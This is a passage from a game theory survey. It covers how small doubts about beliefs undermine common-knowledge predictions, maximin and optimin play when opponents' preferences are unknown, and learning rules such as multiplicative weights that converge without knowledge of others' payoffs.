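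Harsanyi also assumed in most of the work that all players' beliefs derive from the same lottery. This is the common prior that Dekel and Gul found hard to justify for preferences. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* calls such games consistent and shows that their basic distribution is essentially unique. In inconsistent games, no single lottery could have produced all the players' beliefs.

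In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson criticised game theorists for assuming too much common knowledge of this kind. He argued that the rules of an auction may be common knowledge, but one bidder's probability estimates about another's preferences are not. He expected game theory to become more realistic only if theorists repeatedly weakened such assumptions. The criticism matters less where everyone has seen the same statistics, as professional bidders may have. It applies fully to two strangers like Ruth and Carl, who have no shared figure for how many people are fair.

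### How much small doubts can change

Wilson's criticism is more serious because small errors in the assumed beliefs can have large effects, as Weinstein and Yildiz proved in 2007 in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. In one of their examples, two players each decide whether to attack. A player who stays out gets 0. An attacker gets θ if both attack and θ − 1 if only one does. If it is common knowledge that θ is 0.4, the players may both attack or both stay out. Attacking is then worthwhile for a player who thinks the other will attack with probability at least 0.6.

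Weinstein and Yildiz then add electronic mail in two ways. In one version, θ is equally likely to be −0.4 or 0.4. One player learns which, the computers exchange messages if it is 0.4, and each message has a 1 in 2 chance of being lost. Staying out is dominant when θ is −0.4, and by the same induction as before, everyone stays out. The other version replaces −0.4 with 1.2, which makes attacking dominant. A player waiting for a reply believes with probability 2/3 that the other did not receive the last message. If players who missed that message attack, the waiting player should attack too, because 2/3 is more than 0.6, and so everyone attacks.

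After twenty messages, the players have the same beliefs in both versions through roughly the first twenty levels: beliefs about θ, beliefs about each other's beliefs about θ, and so on. Yet they stay out in one version and attack in the other. An economist who knew only these levels of belief could not predict whether they would attack.

The general theorem covers any game in which each action is dominant for some payoff function that the players might have. If an action is rationalizable for a player in a model with finitely many types, it can be made the only rationalizable one by changing the player's beliefs slightly at the first k levels, for any k, and more freely at higher levels. It then remains the only rationalizable action after any further change that is small enough. The theorem holds even if only models with a common prior are allowed. Theorists who select one equilibrium from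 several therefore can't defend the choice as robust to small mistakes about what the players believe. The only predictions that are robust in this sense are those that hold for every rationalizable action.

Small changes in beliefs make no difference when each player has only one rationalizable action, as with Up and Left when it is common knowledge that Ruth is selfish and Carl is fair. In repeated games, by contrast, Weinstein and Yildiz show in *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games* that slight changes in beliefs can single out any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what the others cannot prevent them from getting.

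*On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* objects that this test is often too demanding, because it relaxes every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs at once. For example, bidders in an auction may be unsure what the object is worth to others but still rule out that anyone would prefer to lose money.

Kajii and Morris consider only cases where, before anyone receives any information, the payoffs are almost certain to be those of a given game. They call an equilibrium of that game robust if, whatever form the remaining uncertainty takes, the uncertain game has an equilibrium in which the players behave in nearly the same way. Neither version with attackers is close enough to the original game to meet the near-certainty condition, because θ had only an even chance of being 0.4.

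Almost every game with two players and two actions each has exactly one robust equilibrium. If there are two pure equilibria, each player needs some minimum probability that the other will play their part in an equilibrium before playing their own. The equilibrium is robust if the two players' minimum probabilities add up to less than 1. Two fair players must each expect cooperation with probability at least 2/5. The total is 4/5, so cooperation is robust, and if both players are almost certain to be fair, a few stray hints or lost messages cannot rule cooperation out. In game b, each player must expect B with probability at least 2/3. The total is 4/3, so B is not robust. The rule works because, when the total is less than 1, players who are very likely to have the expected payoffs are also very likely to have enough common p-belief in them.

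In larger games there may be no robust equilibrium. Kajii and Morris describe three players in a circle who each choose Heads, Tails or Safe. Safe gives a payoff of 1/4. Heads and Tails give 1 if the player differs from the previous player's Heads or Tails, −1 if the two match, and 0 if the previous player chose Safe. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose Safe, and it is strict. But suppose there is a tiny chance that one player is bound to choose Heads. The next player will choose Tails if she thinks this is likely enough, the player after her may then want to choose Heads, and so on. Kajii and Morris construct a pattern of information in which this spreads until nobody ever chooses Safe. This cannot happen if the number of possible states is limited or the players' information is independent, because all strict equilibria are then robust.

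Small doubts about payoffs also weaken the case for repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated actions, which many theorists had argued players should do. An action is weakly dominated if another is never worse and sometimes better. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Left weakly dominates Right for Column. Once Right is eliminated, Top weakly dominates Bottom for Row. But suppose Row is almost sure of Left and thinks Column might have unusual payoffs that favour Right. If Right seems even slightly more likely to her than Middle, she should play Bottom. Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, show that when players have small doubts of this kind, they can justify eliminating weakly dominated actions only once. That first elimination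 is safe because players know their own payoffs. After it, they may eliminate only strictly dominated actions, because a tiny doubt can decide between tied actions but cannot outweigh a definite advantage. This weaker procedure permits cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, which Nash equilibrium rules out.

### Do people ever have common knowledge?

Economists usually treat common knowledge as an idealization that a public announcement comes close to achieving. In two papers published in 2018, the philosopher Harvey Lederman argued that people do not have it even in the most favourable cases. In one argument, Ruth and Carl are looking at a mast that looks 3 metres tall to both of them. Nobody's eyesight is perfect, so for all Ruth knows, it looks a centimetre shorter to Carl. If it did, then for all he knew, it would look a centimetre shorter still to her.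 After 200 such steps, the reasoning leads to a situation in which the mast looks only a metre tall to one of them. It is therefore not common knowledge that the mast is more than a metre tall, although both can easily see that it is.

Daniel Immerman defended the possibility of common knowledge in a 2022 reply. The argument against it depends on the doubt recurring at every height, which need not happen. If the organiser owns only two masts, one of 3 metres and one of 50 centimetres, Ruth can tell at a glance which one Carl is looking at. But then Ruth and Carl need common knowledge of what the organiser owns, and a sceptic will ask how they got it.

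The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents weaker notions, such as common p-belief, as more plausible models for cases where common knowledge seems impossible. With two very different masts, Ruth and Carl can easily be almost certain at every level. But if all heights are about equally likely, someone who sees the mast as barely tall enough thinks there is an even chance that it looks shorter to the other person, and the doubt spreads to higher levels as it does in the electronic mail game. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found in 1993 that such doubt can change behaviour. They let the two potential attackers observe θ with a small error. When θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, both attacking and both staying out are equilibria, but with the error each player attacks if their reading is above 1/2 and stays out if it is below.

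A commenter on *Contra Common Knowledge*, a sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, doubts Aumann's formalization of common knowledge because his theorem that people cannot agree to disagree seems so counterintuitive. The usual definition also requires everyone to acquire common knowledge at the same instant, so it can't arise among people who hear the news at slightly different and uncertain times. In 2024 Yannai Gonczarowski and Yoram Moses proposed a definition that allows people to acquire it at different times and agrees with the usual one when time plays no role.

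In the electronic mail game, most people feel that a player who has seen many confirmations should choose B. Lederman attributed the opposite result to the assumption that the players commonly believe each other to be rational. Each step of the induction needs one more level of that belief. Suppose that Carl sees 10 on his screen and thinks that most people in Ruth's position would give up on the induction and play B. If he puts the probability that Ruth will play B above 2/3, he should play B himself, even though the payoffs are no closer to being common knowledge.

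## Maximin when the other player's preferences are unknown

Ruth could avoid these doubts about Carl by using maximin, which requires no knowledge of his preferences. But this can give her a much lower payoff if it means ignoring something she does know.

### A best reply to some conjecture

The next table contains only Row's payoffs, because she doesn't know Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
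| **Risky** | 10 | 0 |
| **Safe** | 1 | 1 |

Safe is her maximin strategy and guarantees 1. Playing Risky with any probability p would lower the guarantee to 1 − p. If she knows that Left is dominant for Column and that he is rational, she can expect him to play Left, and Risky then gives her 10, which is 9 more than Safe. Otherwise she has to estimate the probability q that he plays Left. Risky gives her 10q on average, which is more than 1 whenever q is above 1/10.

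Safe is therefore a best reply for someone who thinks Left very unlikely. In fact, every maximin strategy in a finite two-player game is a best reply to some conjecture, and von Neumann's minimax theorem explains why:

1. By the theorem, Column has a strategy t that holds Row to her security level, v, even if he would never want to use it.
2. Against t, nothing gives Row more than v.
3. Her maximin strategy gives her at least v against every strategy, including t, so it is a best reply to t.

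In Harsanyi's game, t is a fair coin toss between Left and Right. With three or more players, t may be a joint plan. Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out that Row's conjecture may then have to treat the others' choices as linked.

So Row is irrational to use maximin only if her information rules out every conjecture that would justify it. In the example, very little information is enough to rule them out. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that Left is dominant for Column, and she expects him to play Right if it isn't. Risky then gives her 2 on average, twice as much as Safe, even though she thinks he will probably play Right.

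How little she needs to know depends on the payoffs. If Safe paid 8, Left would have to be more than 80 percent likely before Risky was better. The threshold for the table of euros is in between. If Ruth loses half a unit for every euro of advantage, her maximin action is Up, and she should abandon it once she thinks Carl is more than 40 percent likely to cooperate.

### Worst cases over a range of probabilities

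These thresholds assume that Row can assign a single probability to Column's choice. Ellsberg questioned this assumption in 1961. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that black has a probability below 1/3, and the second implies a probability above 1/3. These people seem to dislike bets with unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

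Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the best-known account of such choices in 1989. In their model, a person considers a set of probability distributions, values each option at its lowest expected utility over that set, and picks the option with the highest value. Someone who thinks the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3 makes the choices Ellsberg described. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preferences. Under one of these axioms, a person who is indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either one, since a mixture can serve as a hedge.

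The lowest probability of Left in Row's set determines her choice. If her set runs from 20 to 90 percent, she values Risky at 2 and plays it. If it runs from 5 to 95 percent, she values Risky at 0.5 and plays Safe. Maximin is the extreme case in which her set includes every probability from 0 to 1, so a player can be quite averse to ambiguity without using maximin.

Hedging also partly answers Ellsberg's complaint that no belief makes a maximin mixture better than every action in it. In Harsanyi's game, if Row considers every probability possible, she values Top at 0, Bottom at 1 and her maximin mixture at 3/2. But this answer is fragile, because once her random device selects Top, she again faces a worst case of 0 and would rather play Bottom.

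James Dow and Sérgio Werlang brought ambiguity aversion into the theory of equilibrium in 1994, and Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey extended their approach to any number of players in 2000. In these models, the players predict what the others will do but do not fully trust their predictions. In a simple version, Row gives weight 1 − δ to her expected payoff under the prediction and weight δ to the worst payoff that her action could bring. Eichberger and Kelsey showed that the players' behaviour is close to a Nash equilibrium when their distrust is slight and becomes maximin when it is great. If Row predicts that Column will certainly play Left, she values Risky at 10(1 − δ), so she plays Safe only if δ is above 9/10. Column's payoffs affect only the prediction, so they matter less to Row as δ rises.

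Many Bayesians, who hold that a rational person has a single probability for everything that matters to a decision, regard Ellsberg's pattern of choices as a mistake. More practically, they also object that players are rarely totally ignorant. Row has usually met people like Column, and she knows that most people prefer more money to less. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in 1982 that she should turn whatever she knows about her opponent into a probability and maximize her expected payoff.

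Harsanyi ridiculed maximin on similar grounds in 1975, in a critique of the philosopher John Rawls. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in the city and a good one in Chicago. Taking the good job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Someone who used maximin would have to take the dull job, however small the risk of a crash.

Bayesian reasoning gives Row less clear guidance when she has no information at all. If she treats Column's two actions as equally likely, Risky has an expected payoff of 5, and she chooses it. But if Column had ten versions of Right, all with the same effect on her payoff, treating his eleven actions as equally likely would give Left a probability of 1/11, and she would switch to Safe. Her maximin strategy does not depend on how finely she divides his options.

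Minimax regret also uses only Row's own payoffs, but it leads to a much bolder choice. If she plays Risky with probability 9/10, her expected payoff is at most 0.9 below the best she could have got, whatever Column does. If she plays Safe, the shortfall could be 9. So not knowing Column's preferences is not enough reason to use maximin, because Row must also care more about her worst payoff than about missed opportunities.

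### Unprofitable games

Harsanyi nevertheless argued, in 1966 and again in a 1977 book, that rational players should use maximin in unprofitable games, where equilibrium gives each player no more than maximin guarantees. His own 1964 example is such a game. Aumann and Maschler discussed a similar game in 1972. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) reports that they did not know what to recommend but thought maximin seemed preferable. By 1985 Aumann found it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

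Row expects 3/2 from either her maximin strategy or her equilibrium mixture, but the equilibrium mixture gives her that much only if Column plays his equilibrium strategy. The case for maximin is even stronger if she is unsure of Column's payoffs, since she needs them to calculate her equilibrium mixture.

The players cannot both expect maximin and both want to use it. If Column expects Row to play Top with probability 1/4, he should play Left, which gives him 3.25 on average, compared with 0.5 from Right and 1.6 from his own maximin mixture. This does not hurt Row, who still gets 3/2, but if she expects him to play Left, she should play Top and get 3. A textbook that recommended maximin to both players would therefore give each a reason to disregard its advice.

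The two sides disagree less than they seem to if mixed strategies describe what players expect of each other, as Aumann and Brandenburger proposed. Given Row's equilibrium belief about Column in Harsanyi's game, every mixture of her actions is a best reply, so she can hold that belief and still use her maximin strategy. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that if an equilibrium of any two-player game gives a player exactly her security level, each of her maximin strategies is a best reply to the opponent's equilibrium strategy.

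Later researchers studied when games are unprofitable. Manfred Holler characterized the two-by-two case in 1990, and Pruzhansky studied larger games with equilibria in which players use all their actions. He found necessary and sufficient conditions, for any number of players, for maximin to yield the same expected payoffs as equilibrium. He also used maximin strategies to compare payoffs across equilibria. When John Morgan and Martin Sefton tested some unprofitable games in 2002, their subjects sometimes favoured maximin and sometimes equilibrium.

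### When two maximin players do better

Hargreaves Heap and Seven ask whether people who treat every interaction as zero-sum earn less than people who play equilibrium strategies. They suggest several reasons why someone might use zero-sum rules anyway. One is that these rules require less information than Nash equilibrium, which they describe as relying on common knowledge of both payoff functions. They conclude that maximin in particular may be a more plausible description of behaviour when players are unsure of each other's preferences.

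Aumann and Brandenburger's theorems show that the claim about common knowledge is too strong. Hargreaves Heap and Seven make a weaker claim elsewhere, that players need to know the other's payoffs "at least in a probabilistic sense". Unlike a maximin player, a player who tries to reason her way to an equilibrium still needs some idea of what the other player wants.

Their main example is a symmetric game, so one table of Row's payoffs is enough.

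| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| **y** | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| **z** | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose x with probability 1/2 and y and z with probability 1/4 each. A maximin player never chooses x, which could yield 0, and instead chooses y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8. This guarantees an expected payoff of 5.5, while the equilibrium mixture guarantees only 2.5. A minimax player chooses x and z with equal probability. The next table gives the expected payoff of each type of player against each type of opponent.

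| | Against Nash | Against maximin | Against minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 5.75 | 5.625 | 4.5 |
| **Maximin** | 5.75 | 6.125 | 5.5 |
| **Minimax** | 5.75 | 4.625 | 4.5 |

Two maximin players get 6.125 each, while two Nash players get 5.75 each. Maximin players choose y more often, and y is the action that both Nash and maximin players most want their opponent to choose. Against any of the three types, a maximin player does at least as well as a Nash player. If people inherited or imitated these rules and never adapted their play, maximin could spread through a population of Nash players, but not the other way round.

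The comparison would be less favourable if people adapted, because maximin is not a best reply to itself. Someone who knew that the opponent was using maximin could average 7.625 by choosing y every time. The maximin player would be no worse off, since she would then get 6.5.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven find the same pattern in an economic model of conflict. Two rivals each divide 100 units of a resource between arms and production, and they share the total output in proportion to their arms. In equilibrium, each spends 50 on arms and ends up with 50. A maximin player prepares for a rival who spends everything on arms. There would then be little output to fight over, so she spends only 41.4. Two such players end up with 58.6 each, because their pessimism leads them to spend less on arms, not because either intends to be generous.

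### How common these games are

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that in a game between two players with two actions each, maximin can never give both players more than every equilibrium does. When one player has at least two actions and the other at least three, maximin can do this in some games, and in some of those it still does when every payoff changes slightly.

They also prove that two classes of finite two-player games are equally large: those in which some pair of maximin strategies is better for both players than every equilibrium, and those in which some equilibrium is better for both than every pair of maximin strategies. Both classes are infinite, so "equally large" means only that their members can be paired one to one, as the even numbers can be paired with the whole numbers. The theorem does not mean that a player is equally likely to meet either kind of game.

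Their count of symmetric games with three actions per player, which covers only pure strategies, is more informative. A third of these games have exactly one pure equilibrium, so players don't have to choose among several. Among these, maximin leads to the equilibrium in 72.72 percent of games. Maximin is better for both players in 3.86 percent, and the equilibrium is better for both in 23.42 percent, about six times as often.

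Two variants of the game with 6.125 show that the ranking of equilibrium and maximin play can reverse even when the equilibrium payoff, the maximin strategy and its guarantee stay the same. The first variant subtracts 4 from each player's payoffs when the opponent chooses x and adds 3 when the opponent chooses y or z, which leaves best replies unchanged. The equilibrium then gives 5.25, and z becomes the only maximin strategy, with a guarantee of 4. Two maximin players get 6 each. The second variant also adds 1 when the opponent chooses y and subtracts 1 when the opponent chooses z. The equilibrium payoff, maximin strategy and guarantee don't change, but two maximin players now get only 5 each.

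Minimax can't produce such gains. If Row uses a minimax strategy, Column gets at most his security level, which is no more than he gets in any equilibrium. The same holds for Row if Column uses minimax. When both use it in the game above, they get 4.5 each instead of 5.75. A player might accept this to punish someone or to win a contest, but not because minimax requires less information about her own preferences.

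### What caution can cost

A maximin player guards against everything the opponent could do, including things the opponent would never want to do. Consider two firms that sell the same product. Each unit brings a profit of 12 euros minus 1 euro for every unit the two firms produce in total. In equilibrium each firm produces 4 units and earns 16 euros. A maximin firm assumes that its rival will produce at full capacity. If each firm's capacity is 6 units, a maximin firm produces 3, and two such firms earn 18 euros each because their lower output keeps the price up. If capacity is 10, each produces 1 unit and earns 10 euros. If it is 12 or more, both close down, even though neither firm would use the extra capacity in equilibrium. These numbers follow from a more general model in Hargreaves Heap and Seven's paper.

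Ismail makes a similar point by adding an action called Trick to an unprofitable game.

| | Left | Right | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | −0.01, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 | −0.01, 0 |
| **Trick** | 0, −0.01 | 0, −0.01 | 0, 0 |

Without Trick, Row can guarantee 3 by playing Top and Bottom with equal probability, and Column can guarantee 4. These are also their equilibrium payoffs. With Trick available, the same mixtures could result in a payoff of −0.01, so both players' maximin strategy is now Trick, and they get 0 each. The old equilibrium is still an equilibrium, because a player who switched from it to Trick would get 0 instead of 3 or 4.

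Row's old mixture gives her 3 unless Column plays Trick, so giving it up makes sense only if she thinks Trick is at least 99.7 percent likely. She might think so if she knew that Column used maximin, since Trick is the best reply to Trick. Otherwise, she gives up 3 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01.

The cost can fall on the other player too, as in another of Hargreaves Heap and Seven's games.

| | Left | Right |
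|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 1 | 2, 3 |

Top is dominant for Row. Column's maximin action is Right, because Left could give him only 1. When they play Top and Right, each gets 3, although Column could have raised both payoffs to 5 by playing Left. Left is better for him if he thinks Top is more likely than Bottom, so he doesn't need to be sure what Row wants.

### Optimin

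In these examples, maximin players guard against choices that would also hurt the opponent. *One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2020) proposes a criterion called optimin that excludes such choices. It evaluates non-binding agreements on what each player will do. An agreement's value to a player is the lowest payoff she could get by keeping it if the others either keep it too or make a change that would benefit them with the rest of the agreement held fixed. An agreement is an optimin if no other agreement raises one player's value without lowering another's.

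Ismail illustrates it with this game:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100 each | 100, 105 | 0 each |
| **Middle** | 105, 100 | 95 each | 0, 210 |
| **Bottom** | 0 each | 210, 0 | 5 each |

In pure strategies, every action guarantees 0, so maximin gives no guidance. The only equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which gives each player 5. If the players agree on Top and Left, Column could gain by switching to Centre, but Row would still get 100. He could also leave her with 0 by switching to Right, but his own payoff would fall from 100 to 0. The agreement is therefore worth 100 to Row and, by the same reasoning, to Column. An agreement on Middle and Centre is worth nothing to either player, because each could gain by betraying the other. Top and Left is the only optimin in pure strategies.

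The value of 100 protects only a player who keeps the agreement. If Row expects Column to take his extra 5 by switching to Centre, she can switch to Bottom and get 210, leaving him with nothing. Column may then prefer Right, which returns the players to the equilibrium. Ismail imagines players who accept a contract not to harm themselves in order to harm others. This contract still allows profitable changes, so optimin does not explain why the players would stay with Top and Left.

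It does solve the problem with Trick, since neither player would gain by switching to it from the old maximin strategies. An agreement on those strategies again gives Row 3 and Column 4. Optimin also makes a distinctive prediction in the traveler's dilemma, which Ismail analyses in a later version of *Maximin equilibrium* (2014). Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers are the same, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Each player has an incentive to undercut the other slightly, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2, which is also the maximin choice.

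The optimin is for both players to name 100. The only profitable change is then to name 99, which would leave the other player with 97. If the reward and penalty are r instead of 2, a profitable change could leave the other player with as little as 101 − 2r. Once r reaches 50, this is less than the 2 that players get by naming 2, and the optimin becomes the equilibrium. Ismail compares this with experiments by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in which about 80 percent of subjects chose the highest number when the reward was small and a similar share chose the equilibrium number when it was large.

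*Correlated optimin* (Seven, 2026) extends the idea to players who receive private recommendations from a mediator, as in correlated equilibrium. A player's value is the least she can expect if the others may disobey any recommendation they would profit from disobeying. For every correlated equilibrium, some correlated optimin guarantees each player at least as much as the equilibrium does. In one two-by-two game, the only correlated equilibrium gives the players 1/2 and 2/3, while a correlated optimin guarantees them 8/15 and 7/10. The second player would gain by disobeying one of the recommendations, but the first player gets 8/15 either way.

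Unlike maximin, optimin depends partly on the opponent's payoffs. If players consider only pure strategies, Row needs to know how Column ranks the possible outcomes of each of her actions, but not how strongly he prefers one to another. Ismail's 2014 version also assumes it is common knowledge that players avoid changes of strategy that don't profit them. If Row drops that assumption and allows for anything Column might do, optimin becomes maximin.

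In the game with Risky and Safe, an agreement on Risky and Left is worth 10 to Row if she knows that Column would not gain by switching to Right when she plays Risky. If she doesn't know this, she must allow for Column playing Right, so the agreement is worth 0 to her and she chooses Safe.

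## Learning to play while knowing only one's own payoffs

Row chose Safe because she had no idea how Column would choose. If she plays against him every day, she can count how often he plays each move. Once he has played Left in twelve rounds out of twenty, she has good reason to try Risky, even if she never learns his payoffs. Learning from an opponent's past moves works well in zero-sum games. In general-sum games, players who know only their own payoffs may never settle into a Nash equilibrium, or may need an extremely long time to find one.

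### Nash's mass-action interpretation

John Nash gave two interpretations of equilibrium in his 1950 doctoral thesis. In one, rational players who know the whole game play it once. He called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". The other assumes players know much less, but he never published it and few theorists knew of it for decades. The economist Jörgen Weibull discussed it at a Nobel seminar, published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994).

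In what he called the mass-action interpretation, Nash imagined a large population of people for each role in the game, with players drawn at random from each population to play against one another. They need not know the game's structure or have "the ability and inclination to go through any complex reasoning processes". They only gather experience of the payoffs from their own actions. If the share of people choosing each action is stable, they learn which actions have the highest payoffs and use only those. The shares then form a Nash equilibrium.

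In Harsanyi's game, for example, 4/5 of the Rows would play Top and half of the Columns would play Left. Nobody has to randomize, and no Row has to know how much Columns value any outcome. If more than 4/5 of the Rows played Top, Columns would find that Right gave them a higher payoff and start switching to it. Bottom would then give Rows a higher payoff, and some of them would switch to it.

But these adjustments could overshoot and cycle. Nash assumed stable shares without showing that they would arise. Weibull's results have the same limitation. He considered populations in which people tend to switch to actions that pay better than average, which requires no knowledge of anyone else's payoffs. If such a population stops changing, it is in a Nash equilibrium. But a population whose members only imitate one another may stop changing outside a Nash equilibrium, because they cannot copy an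 action that nobody uses. Even then, any state to which the population returns after small disturbances is a Nash equilibrium.

### Multiplicative weights

In two-player zero-sum games, simple learning rules do lead average play to equilibrium. One is the multiplicative-weights method, which Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights*, analysed as a way of playing repeated games. A player gives each action a weight, initially 1, and then repeats four steps:

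1. Choose each action with a probability proportional to its weight.
2. After the round, work out what each action would have lost, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each action's weight by βˡ, where l is that action's loss and β is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
4. Use the new weights in the next round.

Suppose Ruth and Carl play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails. Ruth loses 1 if the coins differ, and Carl loses 1 if they match. With β = 1/2, each player halves the weight of the side that would have lost. The table shows three possible rounds, listing the weight of heads first, then tails.

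| Round | Ruth's chance of heads | Carl's chance of heads | Ruth shows | Carl shows | Ruth's new weights | Carl's new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | heads | heads | 1, 1/2 | 1/2, 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | heads | tails | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/5 | tails | tails | 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/2 |

In round 4, both show heads with probability 1/3. Neither has used the other's payoffs. Ruth would make the same calculations if Carl were also trying to match, or if he didn't care about the result.

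The method limits a player's regret, meaning the difference between her average loss and what the best single action would have lost on average against the same opposing play. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996), an earlier account of the algorithm, this difference after T rounds with n actions is at most

Δ = √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n) / T,

provided that the player chooses β to suit T. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, β is about 0.988 and Δ is about 0.012. Luck in drawing the actions adds a further error, which also shrinks as the rounds accumulate. Leaving luck aside, the bound forces average play towards equilibrium:

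1. Let h be the share of rounds in which Carl shows heads. If Ruth had always shown the same side, the better choice would have lost her either h or 1 − h on average, whichever is smaller. This is at most 1/2, so her average loss is at most 1/2 + Δ.
2. By the same argument, Carl's average loss is at most 1/2 + Δ.
3. Exactly one of them loses each round, so their average losses add up to 1. Each therefore loses at least 1/2 − Δ.
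4. Ruth's average loss exceeds the smaller of h and 1 − h by at most Δ. Since she loses at least 1/2 − Δ, the smaller share is at least 1/2 − 2Δ. Carl's frequency of heads is thus within 2Δ of 1/2, and so is Ruth's.

In any other two-player zero-sum game, both players' average strategies also approach optimal strategies, and their average payoffs approach the value of the game. Freund and Schapire used this argument to give a new proof of the minimax theorem.

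Ruth's own guarantee doesn't depend on Carl's aims or on how he chooses. In any game, the most her average payoff can fall below her security level shrinks to zero as play continues. She doesn't need the list of his actions, although she would need it to work out a maximin strategy. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) uses the term "strongly uncoupled" for learning with so little information.

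The method also partly answers Ellsberg's objection to maximin, though only when the game is repeated. In the zero-sum game where Row could guarantee 3/2, playing Top gave her an average of 2.7 against an opponent who played Left nine times out of ten. Multiplicative weights would bring her average close to 2.7 against him, and keep it close to 3/2 or better against a shrewder opponent.

### When players see only their own results

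To update her weights, Ruth needs to know what the action she didn't choose would have lost. People often see only the result of the action they took, but they can still estimate the other losses. If Ruth shows heads with probability 1/4, she can multiply the loss by four when she shows heads and record a loss of zero for heads when she shows tails. This estimate is right on average, though it can be far off in a single round.

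Average play then still approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but the players' actual strategies may not. Ruth's chance of heads moved from 1/2 to 2/3, back to 1/2 and then to 1/3, and it could keep swinging while her average settled. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) studied how fast actual strategies can approach equilibrium when each player sees only their own results. They measured the distance from equilibrium as the total the two players could gain by switching to best replies. For average strategies, this gap can shrink in proportion to T^(−1/2) over T rounds, so reducing it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds. For actual strategies, they proved that no method can guarantee better than T^(−1/4), so the same reduction takes about 10,000 times as many rounds at best.

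The delay arises because a player who reaches equilibrium stops teaching the opponent anything. Suppose Ruth doesn't know which of two games she is playing. The numbers are her chances of losing.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top, first game** | 7/12 | 5/12 |
| **Top, second game** | 9/12 | 3/12 |
| **Bottom, either game** | 4/12 | 8/12 |

Carl's optimal strategy is to toss a fair coin in both games. Ruth's is to play Top with probability 2/3 in the first game and 2/5 in the second. But while Carl tosses his coin, Top and Bottom each lose half the time in either game, so Ruth can't tell from her results which game she is playing. She can learn this only while Carl departs from his optimal strategy, and the closer he gets to it, the less she learns from each round.

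*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that reaches this limit, the T^(−1/4) rate, up to a logarithmic factor, with high probability in every round. The method adds a penalty that grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero, so players keep trying every action. Both players have to use the method.

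*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) shows that if the players also see each other's actions, their actual strategies can approach equilibrium at the faster T^(−1/2) rate. Watching Carl lets Ruth estimate her own payoff in each cell of the table and, because the game is zero-sum, work out her optimal strategy from those estimates.

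### The limits of uncoupled learning

In uncoupled learning, players adjust their play without using the other players' payoff functions. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that a large class of uncoupled rules fails to converge to Nash equilibrium in some general-sum games, even ones with a single equilibrium. Under these rules, each player's mixed strategy changes continuously, at a rate that depends smoothly on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs. The rules are deterministic and do not change over time. The class also requires that play return to equilibrium at an exponential rate after a small displacement. The result does not assume that players are rational or even try to improve their payoffs.

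One example uses a game James Jordan introduced in 1993. Ruth, Carl and Matt each show heads or tails. Ruth gets 1 if she differs from Carl, Carl gets 1 if he differs from Matt, and Matt gets 1 if he differs from Ruth. In the only equilibrium, everyone shows heads with probability 1/2. Suppose an uncoupled rule always leads to equilibrium in this game and in all games with nearly the same payoffs.

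1. Change Matt's payoff for showing heads against Ruth's tails from 1 to 1.1. To keep him indifferent, Ruth must now show heads with probability 0.524, while Carl and Matt stay at 1/2. At this new equilibrium, Ruth's strategy must stand still.
2. Ruth's own payoffs haven't changed, and her rule doesn't use Matt's. So if she is at 0.524 and the others are at 1/2 in the original game, her strategy must stand still there too.
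3. The same holds for any other small change in Matt's payoff. If Ruth drifts away from 1/2 while the others stay there, nothing in her rule draws her back. Carl and Matt have the same problem.
4. Near the equilibrium, a three-by-three matrix describes how each player's rate of change responds to small changes in the three probabilities. Its diagonal contains each player's response to their own drift, so all three diagonal entries are zero.
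5. The diagonal entries of a matrix add up to the sum of its eigenvalues, which determine whether disturbances grow or fade. For every disturbance to fade, all the eigenvalues must have negative real parts, so their sum would have to be negative. It is zero, which contradicts the assumption.

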